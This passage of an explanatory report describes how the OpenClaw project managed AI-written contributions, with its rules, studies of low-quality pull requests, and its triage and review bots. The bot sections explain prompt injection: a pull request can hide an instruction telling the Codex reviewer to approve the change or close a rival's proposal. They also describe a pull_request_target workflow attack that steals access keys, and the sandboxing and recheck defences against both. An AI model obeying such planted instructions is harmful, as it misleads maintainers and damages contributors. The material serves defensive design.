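- **Look at the most expensive sessions afterwards.** They often show an agent reading the same files again and again.
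- **Let agents sit idle.** An unused agent costs nothing, whereas one that builds an unwanted feature costs tokens and then a reviewer's time.

Turning off fast mode belongs first on any such list because it would have cut the May bill by at least 70%. A background job that looks for duplicate issues can usually run more slowly.

Subscriptions can make the same work cheaper still. Tom's Hardware estimated that a $200-a-month Codex Pro subscription included use worth $5,000 to $6,000 at the normal price. The May work without fast mode would then have fitted into about 60 subscriptions, costing $12,000 a month. That price is possible only if the provider is willing to lose money on heavy users and lets one project run dozens of accounts day and night. The Next Web reported in the spring that OpenAI allowed OpenClaw users to run agents through their ChatGPT subscriptions, while Anthropic had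 blocked the equivalent use of Claude. Version 2.0's installer now looks for Claude subscriptions as well, so the terms may have changed and are worth checking before budgeting around subscriptions.

A volunteer project could start by giving agents one job and a fixed monthly budget. At the May prices without fast mode, $1,000 would buy 19,000 to 25,000 requests. If reviewing a pull request took 50 requests, that would cover about 400 to 500 reviews. The 50 is an assumption, because Steinberger did not break the bill down by task, but a project could replace it with its own average after a week's trial.

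## Rules for contributions written with AI

OpenClaw has accepted pull requests written with AI since at least early 2026, when its contribution guide called them "first-class citizens". It continued to accept them through version 2.0, but the conditions changed. The maintainers first asked contributors to say when they had used AI. By the end of August they had dropped that rule, and they now put more weight on evidence that a change works. They also limit how many pull requests one person can have open.

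### How the rules changed

The dates below come from copies of OpenClaw's guidance, so some rules may have started earlier.

| Date | New rules |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Mark AI-assisted work and state how much you tested it; discuss new features first; one thing per pull request |
| 17 February | No large batches of tiny pull requests; no review above about 5,000 changed lines, except in special cases |
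| March | Before-and-after screenshots for visual changes; a review by Codex before submission, for those who have it; no pull requests that only reorganize code |
| July | Useful evidence with every pull request; no more than 20 open per author |
| August (version 2.0) | No duty to disclose AI assistance; discussion first for significant database changes |

In its first set of rules, OpenClaw said it wanted contributors to be open about using AI "so reviewers know what to look for". It also required them to confirm that they understood the code and encouraged them to include their prompts or a session log. Contributors could send small fixes straight away, but they had to raise new features on GitHub or Discord first so that the maintainers could turn down an idea before anyone had built it.

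Limiting each pull request to one concern lets reviewers accept a bug fix without also accepting an unrelated feature. But in February, OpenClaw (2026) encouraged contributors to group very small related fixes, because "each PR has review cost".

The March rules excluded some of the easiest work for an agent to find. OpenClaw refused pull requests that only reorganized code, unless a maintainer had asked for the change as part of a fix. It also refused pull requests that only tried to repair tests already failing in the main code, because the maintainers were tracking those failures themselves. OpenClaw's *pull request template* (2026), the form that contributors fill in, had separate lines for the problem, why it mattered, what changed and what did not change. Reviewers can check the code against the last line. For example, if a contributor writes that saved settings stay the same but the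 code alters them, either the description or the code is wrong.

In its spring guide, OpenClaw made contributors responsible for answering review bots' comments on their work. The only thing the project wanted people to write without AI was an application to become a maintainer.

OpenClaw's *Pull request review flow* accepts many kinds of evidence, including test output, screenshots, recordings and logs. Contributors must remove passwords, private addresses and other people's data before posting it. This behavior proof is more useful than the old statement that a change was "fully tested", because a reviewer can examine it. It is still limited, since a recording of a menu working on a Mac doesn't show whether the menu works on Windows.

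*CI*, a change Koc made to the project's automation, initially set the cap on open pull requests at ten and exempted maintainers. The project later doubled the cap to 20, perhaps because the lower limit was restricting contributors whose work the maintainers wanted. OpenClaw's triage bot, Barnacle, enforces the cap.

Agents may read these rules more often than people do. Users can install ClawHub's *OpenClaw Contributor*, a set of instructions that directs their agents to read OpenClaw's contribution guide first, then the nearby code and tests, before editing anything. Projects that accept agents' work therefore have good reason to write their rules as plain, specific steps.

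### The end of the disclosure rule

OpenClaw lists pull request #132968, titled "docs: remove AI-assistance disclosure requirement for PRs", as part of version 2.0. The release notes give no reason for the change.

The change came late. Its number falls about 99% of the way through the range covered by OpenClaw's main list of maintainer changes, so contributors had opened nearly all the release's pull requests under the old rule. The README still welcomed AI-assisted pull requests.

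The most likely explanation is that the label had stopped being useful. The team and many outsiders were writing their code with agents. If a reviewer has to assume that AI helped with every change, labeling some of them adds little. Steinberger had also told GitHub that nobody cared whether contributors had written the code themselves.

Without the labels, it is harder to count how much of OpenClaw's code was written by AI or to check whether that code breaks more often. The links to agents' work sessions that OpenClaw added in the same release could partly replace the labels, and they are better evidence because they lead to a record of the work.

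### What Steinberger means by "prompt requests"

When an agent writes the code, the contributor mostly supplies the prompt and makes decisions along the way. The same prompt could produce different code with a different model, and a maintainer who knows the program well could improve the prompt and get a better result. Steinberger calls these contributions "prompt requests" because the contributor proposes an idea and the attached code is one attempt at it.

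According to a second-hand account on Stellar Moments, a site that summarizes his interviews, he reads contributors' prompts more than their code and would rather put effort into better tests than into code review. That is a bold position for a program that can read its owner's email and run commands, because a sensible prompt can still produce code with a security hole.

Steinberger judges a contribution by whether its author "actually thought about this feature". For example, an agent can write the code to connect OpenClaw to a new search service in minutes, but the contributor should still have considered whether it belongs in the main program or in a plugin, how it affects people who already use another service, and who will repair it when the service changes. Much of this can be answered without programming experience, and even an experienced developer may not have considered it if they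 let an agent run overnight.

Finished code rarely shows how a contributor arrived at it. Two people could submit the same ten lines, one after running into a bug and asking an agent to find the cause, the other after telling an agent to find something it could fix. A transcript of the session would show this difference, along with which other solutions the agent tried, which tests failed, and whether the contributor questioned a doubtful assumption or just typed "continue". A reviewer who sees that the agent never managed to reproduce the bug can start by trying to reproduce it.

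Transcripts are long, though, and may contain private information. They help a reviewer understand an honest contributor but offer little protection against a dishonest one, who can edit them or leave out the embarrassing parts.

### Newcomers and "software factories"

OpenClaw is unusually easy for its users to change. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger explains that he gave the agent information about its own source code and the harness it runs in. A user who notices a fault can therefore ask the agent to look for the cause in its own code.

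This helps explain the newcomers Koc described, who were not developers and had a specific problem to solve. According to GitHub, the maintainers looked for the promising idea in such a contribution, then helped its author finish it or rewrote it themselves. That takes more time than closing the pull request, but the maintainers hear from users who would once have filed a bug report at most.

People with no particular problem to solve also use the same tools. In *A statistical study of PRs opened on openclaw/openclaw*, Bathija (2026) found one contributor who submitted 106 pull requests in a day, with a median gap of three seconds between them. Nobody can read a change in three seconds, so a program must have sent them. Lehman's "software factories", which searched the project for issues, probably worked much the same way.

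Bathija works at Greptile, which sells AI code review and reviews pull requests for OpenClaw, so the company has a close view of the project but also a commercial interest in the problem. By its figures, pull requests rose from two a week in December 2025 to 3,400 a week in February 2026, while the share that maintainers merged fell from about 48% to less than 9.3%. That left roughly 3,100 pull requests a week unmerged in February. The 48% figure means little because it is based on only eight or nine pull requests a month.

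Many contributors duplicated each other's work. More than ten people independently tried to add the search service SearXNG, and four of them gave their pull requests the same title. Six fixed the same language-setting bug in another search tool, and five found the same fault in the code that runs agents. Bathija blames the shared tools, because people who give similar prompts to the same few agents get similar results. But popular projects received duplicate fixes before agents existed, and a bug that annoys thousands of users will attract several fixes however people write them. Agents probably made this worse by cutting the time between noticing a bug and submitting a fix, so fewer people saw that somebody else had already submitted one.

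Bathija also found that maintainers merged 35% of pull requests that reorganized code and 9% of those that added features, and concluded that contributions requiring a deep understanding of the program do better. OpenClaw's rules may explain the difference more simply. Since March at the latest, outsiders could submit code reorganizations only when a maintainer had asked for them, and maintainers may have written many of the others themselves.

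The size of version 2.0 implies that the merge rate was much higher by the summer. Outsiders alone probably didn't cause the rise, since in Bathija's data even people with five or more pull requests got only 18.6% of them merged. The maintainers probably switched from direct commits to pull requests, which would explain the rise better.

### What studies of other projects found

The most detailed study of unwanted AI contributions is *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026). "AI slop" is a common insult for low-quality material mass-produced with AI. The researchers searched 10,000 popular, established GitHub projects for pull requests whose title or label included terms such as "slop" or "AI spam". After removing false matches by hand, they had 1,786 pull requests from 76 projects, dating from July 2024 to July 2026.

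The monthly number of cases rose from 62 in January 2026 to 342 in May, then stayed about level. Some of the increase may be due to the word "slop" becoming more popular. About 42% of the sample came from two projects, Transformers (Hugging Face's library of AI models) and Click (a Python tool for building command-line programs). The typical affected project had four or five cases.

Maintainers merged 11 of the 1,786, or 0.6%. This is not a merge rate for AI-written code in general, because the study included only pull requests that somebody had already marked as slop. The other findings are more useful:

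- Half of the pull requests that maintainers closed without merging were closed within about six hours.
- Two thirds linked to a reported issue, so a link is weak evidence of quality.
- Only 13.9% disclosed AI use at the start. Another 1.6% did so after a maintainer asked.
- The median author had just one flagged pull request across all the projects, and the most active had 52.
- The largest group, 439, had no explanation from the maintainer. Among the stated reasons were breaking the project's AI policy (141), duplicating another pull request (76) and lacking proof that the change worked (67).

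OpenClaw is unlikely to be in this sample, because the selection favoured projects with a long development history and OpenClaw began only in November 2025. Even if it had qualified, the search might have missed its rejected pull requests, because OpenClaw uses labels such as "too-many-prs" that contain none of the search terms.

The findings on duplicates and missing proof probably still apply to OpenClaw, since its maintainers had the same complaints. The figure of one pull request per author may not apply, because OpenClaw attracted people who sent hundreds, and its fame gave them more reason to do so.

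Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report a more favourable result in *From Conversation to Contribution*. They collected 13,360 conversations between developers and AI coding assistants from chat logs saved alongside the code in 1,356 open-source projects, and compared them with each project's history. After a project started using AI, it tended to have more active contributors, and the work was less concentrated among a few people. They found no broad decline in code quality or in the share of pull requests merged.

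This is good evidence about small projects. After the researchers removed trivial and inaccessible projects, 1,240 remained, with 2,369 contributors in total, or about two each. In a project that size, the person who prompts the agent often has to maintain the resulting code. OpenClaw credited 933 people in a single release, and most of them will never have to maintain what they sent. The sample would also have included OpenClaw only if somebody had saved the right kind of chat logs in its repository.

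Fang and colleagues also surveyed developers from these projects, but received only 25 replies to 589 invitations, so the results are only suggestive. The respondents expected other people's AI-written code to be harder to maintain than their own. 68% were willing to share their chats, which is encouraging for a project that wants transcripts. Those who were reluctant worried about looking incompetent, giving reviewers more to read or revealing ideas to competitors.

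### Five ways to handle AI-written contributions

A project can welcome AI-written contributions, cap their number, require disclosure, accept contributions only from people whom somebody trusts, or ban AI-written contributions. Several of these rules can be combined. OpenClaw, for example, now welcomes AI-written contributions but caps their number.

ZeroClaw, another open-source agent project, welcomes AI-assisted work and goes further than OpenClaw in ignoring where it came from. Its rules forbid notes crediting an AI tool but require contributors to paste in the results of the relevant checks. Welcoming AI-assisted work attracts the most help, including from people who can't program, and lets reviewers judge the change itself, but it also creates the most review work. AutoGPT, an older agent project, built a system that uses eight agents to test a pull request. According to GitHub's *Your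 contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?*, the system became so expensive that AutoGPT now uses it only on very small or very large changes.

Automatic tests alone do not solve this. The makers of the drawing software tldraw received AI-written pull requests that looked good and passed every check. But tldraw's *stay away from my trash* recounts that the contributors ignored the project's form and often abandoned the work before signing the contributor agreement. Some had sent dozens of pull requests to dozens of other projects.

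OpenClaw had to build its own limit on open pull requests, but other projects no longer need to, because GitHub introduced a built-in one in June (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*, 2026). Each project chooses the number and can exempt people it trusts. Drafts don't count toward the limit, but pull requests opened by a person's AI agent do. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT said in GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* that the feature had "helped us want to review pull requests again".

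A cap takes little effort to enforce, treats everyone alike and makes prolific contributors choose their best work. It would have left the sender of 106 pull requests with 20 at most. But it does not limit the total, since 500 people with 20 each could still fill a queue with 10,000. It would also have missed most of the slop that Raskin and colleagues studied, because the typical author sent only one. And it holds back good contributors when reviewers are slow, because anyone at the cap must wait for a decision before sending more.

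Ghostty, a terminal program, **requires contributors to disclose all AI use**, name the tool and describe how much it did. They must also be able to explain the code without AI's help. Reviewers can then ask better questions and look for the mistakes that agents tend to make. The weakness is that careless contributors ignore the rule. Nesbitt (2026) made fun of this in a mock internet standard, noting that older contribution rules relied on contributors being able to feel embarrassment. He defines the person responsible for an OpenClaw agent as "whoever last edited the config file".

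Disclosing AI use can also count against a contributor. In July, developers of GHC, the main Haskell compiler, argued over a policy of this kind. Moritz (2026) asked whether some colleagues would still object to AI-assisted work that met every condition in the policy. If so, Moritz wrote, the label would single out work that the project did not really accept. Contributors who expect this have a reason not to disclose. OpenClaw's early rules avoided some of this problem by promising AI-assisted work equal status, but they still depended on contributors being honest about their AI use.

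**A project can admit only vouched contributors.** Ghostty's creator, Mitchell Hashimoto, also built a system called Vouch. As Bathija describes it, people can contribute only after somebody has vouched for them, and the project can flag those who behave badly. Hashimoto hopes that projects with similar values will eventually share these decisions. The system keeps out strangers' agents, and rejecting each pull request takes reviewers almost no effort. But it is hard on newcomers. Under such a rule, somebody would have had to vouch for each of the 569 new contributors to version 2.0.

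A good record is also only a rough guide to whether a pull request will be merged. OpenClaw's maintainers merged 8.2% of pull requests from first-time contributors and just 18.6% of those from contributors with five or more pull requests. They also found that people can fake a record.

A milder rule restricts AI only for beginners. Transformers does not allow AI-written code in a first contribution. Members of another project debated banning AI for a newcomer's first ten contributions. Supporters hoped the ban would teach people to take responsibility for their work. Yeonguk (2026) argued in that debate that the community was worth preserving, rather than the production of code. Sameer Mesiah objected that "AI-assisted" covers everything from learning about unfamiliar code to sending dozens of pull requests with an agent, and that a ban could leave maintainers with more teaching to do.

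Click **bans** all generative AI. The *AI Usage Policy* of asyncutils, a much smaller project, rejects pull requests that AI wrote entirely or mostly, but lets people use AI to understand existing code or write out well-known algorithms. The stated reason is that a language model makes mistakes and cannot be held accountable for them, so a person must understand and answer for every change. A ban is easy to state and spares reviewers from arguing about quality.

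A ban is much harder to enforce. In 117 of the cases Raskin and colleagues examined, the maintainer's only stated reason was that the change looked AI-generated. Only about 4% of all the contributors in the study protested, so false accusations may be uncommon, although some people will have left without complaining. A ban also excludes careful contributors who admit to using AI, but not those who hide it. It would make no sense for OpenClaw, because the maintainers would have to give up their own way of working. It better suits a small, stable project where a few people can write everything the program needs and would rather do that than review strangers' code.

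## How bots sort and review incoming pull requests

Two bots handle a pull request before a maintainer decides whether to merge it. Barnacle applies fixed rules and uses no AI. ClawSweeper uses a language model to read the change, then posts a review. It can also close some issues and pull requests itself.

Both bots changed during 2026. The project's guide to its review process dates from July, so it describes roughly what contributors encountered during the development of version 2.0. OpenClaw's *clawsweeper*, a longer account of ClawSweeper, dates from November and includes features added after the release.

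### Barnacle's fixed checks

Barnacle runs on GitHub and responds to a pull request with a label, a comment or a closure. In July, OpenClaw listed the cases in which it may act:

- The description is mostly empty or does not explain the problem.
- There is no useful evidence that the change works.
- The change touches only documentation, tests, code structure or build machinery, and has no link to a maintainer's request.
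- The feature looks like a plugin, or like something for ClawHub, the project's catalogue of add-ons.
- The branch contains unrelated work.
- The author has more than 20 pull requests open.

These checks cost almost nothing to run, and the same pull request always gets the same result. However, fixed rules can easily mistake one kind of change for another. On 16 May, *fix* (vyctorbrzezowski, 2026) proposed changing the rules on who may publish and manage add-ons on ClawHub. Barnacle labelled it as a possible code cleanup that no maintainer had asked for. ClawSweeper later gave it high priority because it affected a security boundary. Barnacle's label did little harm, since the pull request stayed open.

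A separate automatic check looks for evidence in pull requests from outside contributors. According to OpenClaw's early-July guide to CI, the description must include completed sections on the problem and the evidence. If a pull request fails, the contributor can edit the description without changing the code. A coding agent can fill in both sections in seconds, so this check stops only the most careless submissions.

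Maintainers can also trigger a standard response by adding a label that begins with "r:". The automation then posts a fixed comment, closes the item and locks the discussion. One response in Koc's change to the automation directs people with support questions to the project's Discord server. OpenClaw tells coding agents working on the project to use these labels instead of closing such items by hand. This keeps the wording consistent and lets maintainers search closed items by reason.

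### Why Barnacle never runs contributors' code

Barnacle needs permission to change labels and close pull requests. It runs as a GitHub workflow, a script that starts automatically when something happens in a repository. When a pull request comes from a fork, GitHub normally gives the workflow few permissions and withholds the project's secrets, such as access keys for other services. The `pull_request_target` trigger runs the workflow with the project's permissions instead.

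If a workflow with those permissions downloaded a contributor's code and ran its tests, an attacker could rewrite a test to copy the access keys and send them to an outside server. Opening the pull request would be enough to start the attack, even if no maintainer read it. GitHub's *Securely using pull_request_target* therefore warns against building or running untrusted code in workflows that can access secrets.

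Barnacle avoids this risk by running only code that the project already trusts and treating the pull request as data. The evidence check does the same. Contributors' code runs in CI, separately from the bot that can close pull requests.

In June, GitHub (2026) made this kind of attack harder. Its standard tool for downloading code now blocks, by default, attempts to fetch a fork's pull request in a `pull_request_target` workflow. A script can still fetch the code with a different command, and the protection doesn't cover workflows that start from other events, such as a new comment, so projects that build a bot like Barnacle still need to follow the rule.

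### How ClawSweeper reviews a pull request

OpenClaw (2026) created the repository for its ClawSweeper bot on 23 April. The bot first cleared old issues, but by July every new pull request entered its review queue.

Activity on GitHub can trigger a review, and a schedule picks up anything the triggers miss. In November, the scheduler checked new and recently active items every hour, with an extra check every five minutes for the newest. It checked other items less than 30 days old once a day and older ones once a week. Under another November rule, each pull request gets one automatic review and later reviews need a request, so the routine checks probably look for changes and inactivity without running the model each time.

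Under the November settings, the bot's target was about 220 reviews an hour, or 5,280 a day. Contributors had opened roughly 650 issues and pull requests a day during the work on version 2.0, so the bot had room for repeat reviews and the old backlog. Reviews could still be slow, and according to the July guide, contributors should wait several hours before asking on Discord why they had heard nothing.

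ClawSweeper downloads the code and gives Codex up to ten minutes to examine each item. Codex can read the code and related discussions, but it has no credentials to comment, add labels, close anything or merge. When it finishes, ordinary software checks whether Codex altered the downloaded code, and the review fails if it did.

OpenClaw doesn't give Codex write access because Codex reads text written by strangers. A pull request could contain a hidden instruction to approve the change or close a rival's proposal, and the model may follow it by mistake. This is known as prompt injection. Without write access, the worst Codex can do directly is produce a bad review, though that could still mislead a maintainer.

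By November, OpenClaw had added more protection:

- A scanner searches the change for passwords and access keys before the model sees it. A working key stops the review.
- Codex can reach only a short list of websites, including GitHub and OpenClaw's documentation, and can only read from them.
- Any GitHub access key it receives is read-only and expires within an hour.

The protection is weaker when OpenClaw's own coding software runs the review instead of Codex, because there is no file sandbox and the only safeguard is an instruction to the model not to change the code.

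**Storing a report.** Each review produces a file with the decision, the evidence, a suggested comment, technical details of the run and a snapshot hash, which is a digital fingerprint of the issue or pull request at the time of the review. According to *How ClawSweeper reviews OpenClaw issues*, an unofficial account of the first version, each file also recorded the model's confidence, any open questions and the exact version of the main code. In the spring, these files were in a public repository. By November, OpenClaw had moved the main copies to its own storage at Cloudflare, which may make them harder for outsiders to check.

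**Posting a comment.** ClawSweeper keeps one review comment on each item and edits it after every new review, so old verdicts don't pile up. The comment summarizes the change, lists any faults with their priority, and names people who have worked on the same code. It also rates the proof and the code quality separately, on a six-level scale named after crustaceans that runs from "unranked krab" (worst) to "challenger crab" (best). The overall rating is the lower of the two, so excellent code with no proof still gets a low rating.

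**Requesting proof and reviewing again.** In the pull requests described below, ClawSweeper read the source code but did not run the program, so it needs behavior proof from the contributor. Its comment lists what is missing. The contributor supplies it, updates the description and posts "@clawsweeper re-review". In the July guide, OpenClaw asked people not to repeat this command before making the requested changes or use it while a maintainer was working on the pull request.

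### One pull request, with and without proof

*Keep codex account file reads off the menu-build path* (ProspectOre, June 2026) proposed a fix for CodexBar, a Mac menu-bar app for tracking Codex and other coding tools. CodexBar is Steinberger's own project and has a separate repository, but ClawSweeper reviews its pull requests too. The app sometimes read and processed account files while the user was opening the menu, which could make it stall. The fix drew the menu from saved data and refreshed that data in the background.

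Steinberger pushed a revised version at 03:08 UTC on 11 June, and ClawSweeper reviewed it five minutes later. The change added 529 lines and removed 17 across 11 files. The bot reported no fault in the code and rated it "platinum hermit", its rank for a good, normal pull request. But it rated the proof "silver shellfish", the second-lowest rank, and marked the pull request as blocked.

All 55 relevant tests had passed, but they simulated the slow step, so nobody had yet shown that the finished app no longer stalled. ClawSweeper requested a log from a packaged copy of CodexBar to show that two named functions no longer ran when a user opened the menu or switched between services. It also suggested that a maintainer could have Mantis, another of the project's bots, record the evidence.

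ProspectOre built the app and opened its menu 12 times, for three seconds each time because the saved data went out of date after two. A Mac tool recorded what the program was doing every millisecond, and a 13th recording covered switching between services. One recording failed to save, and neither function appeared in the other 12. ProspectOre also checked that the menu was open in all 12, since a recording of an idle app would not have shown the functions either.

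ProspectOre posted these results and requested another review. Steinberger merged the pull request later that day, before ClawSweeper had posted a new verdict. In the closing comment, Steinberger cited the tests, the other automatic checks and a separate AI review, but not the recordings. The merged pull request still has its "needs proof" label and low rating. A maintainer can evidently overrule the bot, and anyone who uses the labels to count how often OpenClaw merged unproven work would wrongly include this case.

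If ProspectOre had never replied, and the pull request had been in the main OpenClaw repository under the November rules, ClawSweeper could have proposed closing it on 25 June, after 14 days without activity. This assumes that "silver shellfish" counts as a low rating. The bot would then have checked the live pull request again and left it open if ProspectOre had pushed a new version that morning. Otherwise it would have closed the pull request and posted a short notice. If ClawSweeper had not acted, the project's general inactivity rule could have closed the pull request a week later, on 2 July.

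### Why a separate step checks again before closing

A review can go out of date within minutes. For example, ClawSweeper might conclude at 10:00 that a bug report duplicates an older one. At 10:05, the person who reported the bug might add a log that points to a different cause. Closing the report based on the 10:00 review would ignore the new evidence.

For this reason the model can only propose a closure. A separate program, which has permission to close items, reads the stored report and fetches the item from GitHub again. It computes a new snapshot hash and compares it with the old one. Any change blocks the closure, unless the only difference is ClawSweeper's own comment. The program also checks whether the item has a protective label or a maintainer as its author. ClawSweeper can close a maintainer's item only after verifying that the main code already does what the item asks for.

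Some of the checks concern linked items. An issue stays open while an open pull request is meant to fix it. Before closing one pull request as a duplicate of another, the program checks that the other could realistically be merged. For instance, the other must have adequate proof and still have a chance of merging cleanly. Without this check, the bot could close a working fix in favor of one that nobody would merge.

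OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper Dashboard* (2026) lists two examples from 1 May. One review recommended keeping #74508, a fix for Telegram messages, and it stayed open. Another recommended closing #72687, which gave image generation a longer time limit, but the software rejected that decision as invalid and did not close the pull request.

The second check can detect that an item has changed since the review, but not whether the review was right. If ClawSweeper misreads a bug report and nobody changes the report for an hour, the hashes will match and the closure can go ahead.

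### Permitted grounds and timers

ClawSweeper may propose a closure only for reasons on a fixed list, which doubled between April and November. The first five reasons come from *ClawSweeper safety model*, an unofficial description of the original bot.

| Grounds for closing | First listed |
|---|---|
| The main code already includes the change | April |
| The problem does not occur in the current main code | April |
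| The work belongs on ClawHub and not in the main program | April |
| The request is too incoherent to act on | April |
| The issue is over 60 days old and has too little information to verify | April |
| It duplicates another item, or a better one has replaced it | Late April |
| The request is clear, but nobody can act on it in this repository | Late April |
| The pull request consists mostly of unrelated or unmergeable changes | By November |
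| An outsider's pull request has a low rating, lacks the requested proof and has been idle for at least 14 days | By November |
| An outsider has abandoned the pull request for at least 30 days, as a draft, while it waits for the author or with failing checks | By November |

The last three apply only to pull requests. This fits the bot's history, since it began mainly as a tool for clearing issues and later handled the large volume of incoming code.

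In November, ClawSweeper could also propose closing, before the model read it, any pull request with more than 50,000 changed lines, unless a maintainer had made an exception. OpenClaw had written two more rules but left them off by default. One would gradually close the weakest old pull requests from contributors with too many open. The other would close pull requests for sound, well-proven features if no maintainer had confirmed that the project wanted them. This would be hard on contributors, who could do everything the bot asked and still have their pull request closed because no maintainer had replied.

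A separate automation closes inactive items without judging their content. In July it worked as follows:

- **Unassigned issues and pull requests** became stale after 14 days without activity. The automation closed them after seven more idle days, so the minimum was 21 days.
- **Pull requests assigned to somebody** became stale 27 days after opening, even if people were still updating them. The automation closed them after seven stale days without activity, so the minimum was 34 days.

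These timers can penalize a contributor for a maintainer's delay, because they don't distinguish someone who has answered every comment and is waiting for a decision from someone who has given up. An update to an unassigned pull request resets its timer, which gives contributors a reason to make small, unnecessary updates. ClawSweeper's 30-day rule is fairer because it requires some sign that the pull request is waiting on its author.

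### The mass closures of April

ClawSweeper became known for how many issues it closed just after it started. Machine Heart's *AI‑Powered Bot ClawSweeper Closes 4,000 OpenClaw Issues in One Day* put the backlog at roughly 5,000 issues and more than 4,000 pull requests. Up to 50 copies of Codex worked through it at once. At the time, the bot paused for five seconds between closures, so closing 4,000 issues would have taken about five and a half hours. The main limits were how many requests GitHub and OpenAI would accept.

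At that time, the bot closed only issues by default, so the 4,000 it closed were bug reports, questions and feature requests. The figure does not measure how it handled pull requests.

After the sweep, the dashboard still had 6,756 open records for the main repository on 1 May, alongside 15,569 archived ones. The archive includes items that people closed themselves, so it is not a count of what ClawSweeper closed. Similarly, of the 15 recent closures listed on the dashboard, all from ClawHub, 11 were marked as closed by somebody else after a review. Three were closed because ClawSweeper found that the main code already had the change, and one had no reason listed.

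The dashboard is better evidence of how much of the queue the bot covered. Of 7,685 open items across three repositories, 7,634 had a review less than a week old, and only 19 had a failed or outdated one. Volunteers could hardly have matched that coverage. However, these numbers don't measure whether the reviews were correct.

### Functions that OpenClaw added and retired

Two days after starting ClawSweeper, OpenClaw created a companion tool, *Clownfish* (2026). It used Codex to classify small groups of related issues and pull requests, and made limited changes when the evidence was strong. ClawSweeper appears to have taken over this work within a week, since its dashboard for 1 May includes results for 371 such groups.

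The dashboard counts 337 of the 371 jobs (91%) as successful, but this mostly means they ran to the end. Of 588 attempts to close or merge something, only 53 (9%) went through: 30 closures and 23 merges. The software blocked 275 attempts and skipped 260. Many of the blocks were probably correct, because in the visible examples the model recommended a merge for a job that did not have permission to merge. The safeguards worked, but the bot spent a lot of effort on actions it could not take.

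By September, ClawSweeper could also make several kinds of repair, which are described in OpenClaw's *ClawSweeper*, a set of instructions for maintainers and their agents. A maintainer could give the bot an issue and have it draft a pull request. The bot could replace a useful pull request that was stuck and credit the original contributor as a co-author. This affects the contributor counts, since someone could be credited in a release even if the project had closed their pull request.

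Two commands handled existing pull requests. "Autofix" repeatedly reviewed and repaired the code, up to ten times for each pull request. "Automerge" did the same and could then merge the result, but only if the latest version had passed ClawSweeper's review and the automatic tests, and nobody had asked for a human review. Maintainers also had to switch on two permissions that were off by default. Otherwise, the bot only labelled the pull request as ready.

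OpenClaw had retired all of these repair and merge functions by November without giving a reason. Most likely, they had become redundant, since maintainers could by then direct agents through shared cloud sessions. In September, OpenClaw also had separate instructions for repair campaigns, in which a maintainer's agents worked through five items by default and no more than 20 per batch. Safety may have been a factor too, because automerge let one system repair code, review its own repair and merge it. However, the project kept automerge for months under strict conditions, so redundancy is the more convincing explanation.

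ClawSweeper's commit review examined changes after they had reached the main code. The CI guide still included it in early July, but OpenClaw retired it later that month, noting that it had no successful runs in its final month. It is unknown whether the software was broken or hardly anyone used it. ClawSweeper therefore did not review merged code in this way for most of the work on version 2.0. Developers could still run a similar review on their own computers before submitting a change.

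| Date (2026) | Change |
|---|---|
| 23 April | OpenClaw creates the ClawSweeper repository |
| Late April | ClawSweeper closes about 4,000 issues in a day |
| By 1 May | Repair jobs and merges are running |
| July | OpenClaw retires commit review |
| September | Autofix and automerge are still in use |
| 15 October | Maintainers' new pull requests start to get an automatic review |
| By November | OpenClaw retires repairs and automatic merging |

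The October change points to a possible gap in the review of version 2.0. OpenClaw still excludes maintainers' older items from automatic reviews. If that exclusion already applied in July and August, maintainers, who probably wrote much of the release, could merge their work without a ClawSweeper review unless they asked for one. They may have used other tools. The CodexBar fix, for example, went through a separate AI review before Steinberger merged it.

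### Missed defects and wrong closures

The ClawHub pull request that Barnacle mislabelled also shows how ClawSweeper can miss a serious fault. ClawHub has personal accounts and shared accounts for organizations. Old membership records could still give one person control over someone else's personal account, which vyctorbrzezowski set out to stop.

ClawSweeper first requested proof, and the author supplied output from a running copy of the system showing that an old member could no longer transfer an add-on or use two other functions. The bot had accepted the proof by 18 May. On 21 May, after the author's last push, it rated the pull request "platinum hermit" and labelled it ready for a maintainer.

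Two days later the bot reviewed the same code and gave it the lowest rating. A former member could still read unpublished files belonging to the other person's add-ons through a fourth route, which the fix had not covered. The proof was genuine but covered only the other three routes. Nobody had merged the pull request in the meantime.

ClawSweeper therefore corrected its own mistake, apparently during a routine review, since the author had not requested another. Under the November rule of one automatic review per pull request, the mistake might have gone unnoticed until somebody asked for a second. That rule saves OpenClaw money and reduces clutter, but a second review seems worth the cost for security changes.

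One case cannot show how often this happens, and OpenClaw has not published an error rate for either bot. The project could estimate ClawSweeper's by counting how many of its closures people reversed, since the bot moves the report out of the archive and schedules a new review when somebody reopens an item. That count would be a minimum, because some people whose items the bot wrongly closed will have filed them again or given up.

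Other projects have to run their own copy of ClawSweeper, since OpenClaw does not review their repositories. The code is free and can run in a mode that only posts reviews. A cautious maintainer could leave it in that mode for a few weeks and read a random sample of 100 proposed closures. If five of them were wrong, a sweep on the scale of April's would, at that error rate, close about 200 valid issues in a day.

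## How maintainers decide what to merge

ClawSweeper reviewed new pull requests, but a maintainer decided whether to merge them. In its July guide to the review process, OpenClaw told contributors that a positive result from the bot was "supporting evidence, not maintainer approval". OpenClaw's *Maintainer Handbook* describes CI and ClawSweeper as "backstops, not brains".

Automerge, which is no longer in use, stretched this rule. A person still chose which pull requests the bot could merge, but the bot could revise the code several times first, so that person may never have seen the final version. OpenClaw's *Review And Validation* told maintainers to use automerge only for trusted pull requests of limited scope, and to handle release-critical or unclear work themselves.

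For ordinary merges, maintainers' agents follow OpenClaw's *merge-pr*, a set of instructions that forbids GitHub's auto-merge option. The merge command must also name the commit that passed the checks, so the merge fails if a contributor pushes new code after the review.

### Reviewing and rewriting a change

OpenClaw's *New Maintainer Guide* (2026), from March, divides the work into three steps, and an agent does much of the handling in each:

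1. **Review.** Codex examines the pull request. The maintainer then works out what the actual problem is and whether this is the best way to fix it.
2. **Prepare.** The agent brings the branch up to date with the main code, makes any repairs and runs the tests.
3. **Merge.** The agent combines the edits into one commit, merges it and closes the pull request.

Maintainers are supposed to stop and think between steps. In pull request #16173, *docs: harden maintainer and advisory workflow*, OpenClaw told them to "understand the code before moving forward" and to stop if they could not confirm that the problem was real or could not test the fix.

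Some maintainers use a second AI tool to help them understand a change. Val Alexander, a community maintainer, told GitHub that for AI-written pull requests "I just press a button" and GitHub Copilot explains what each file is for and how it changed. This saves time in an unfamiliar part of the program, but the maintainer then starts from a model's description, which may leave out an important line.

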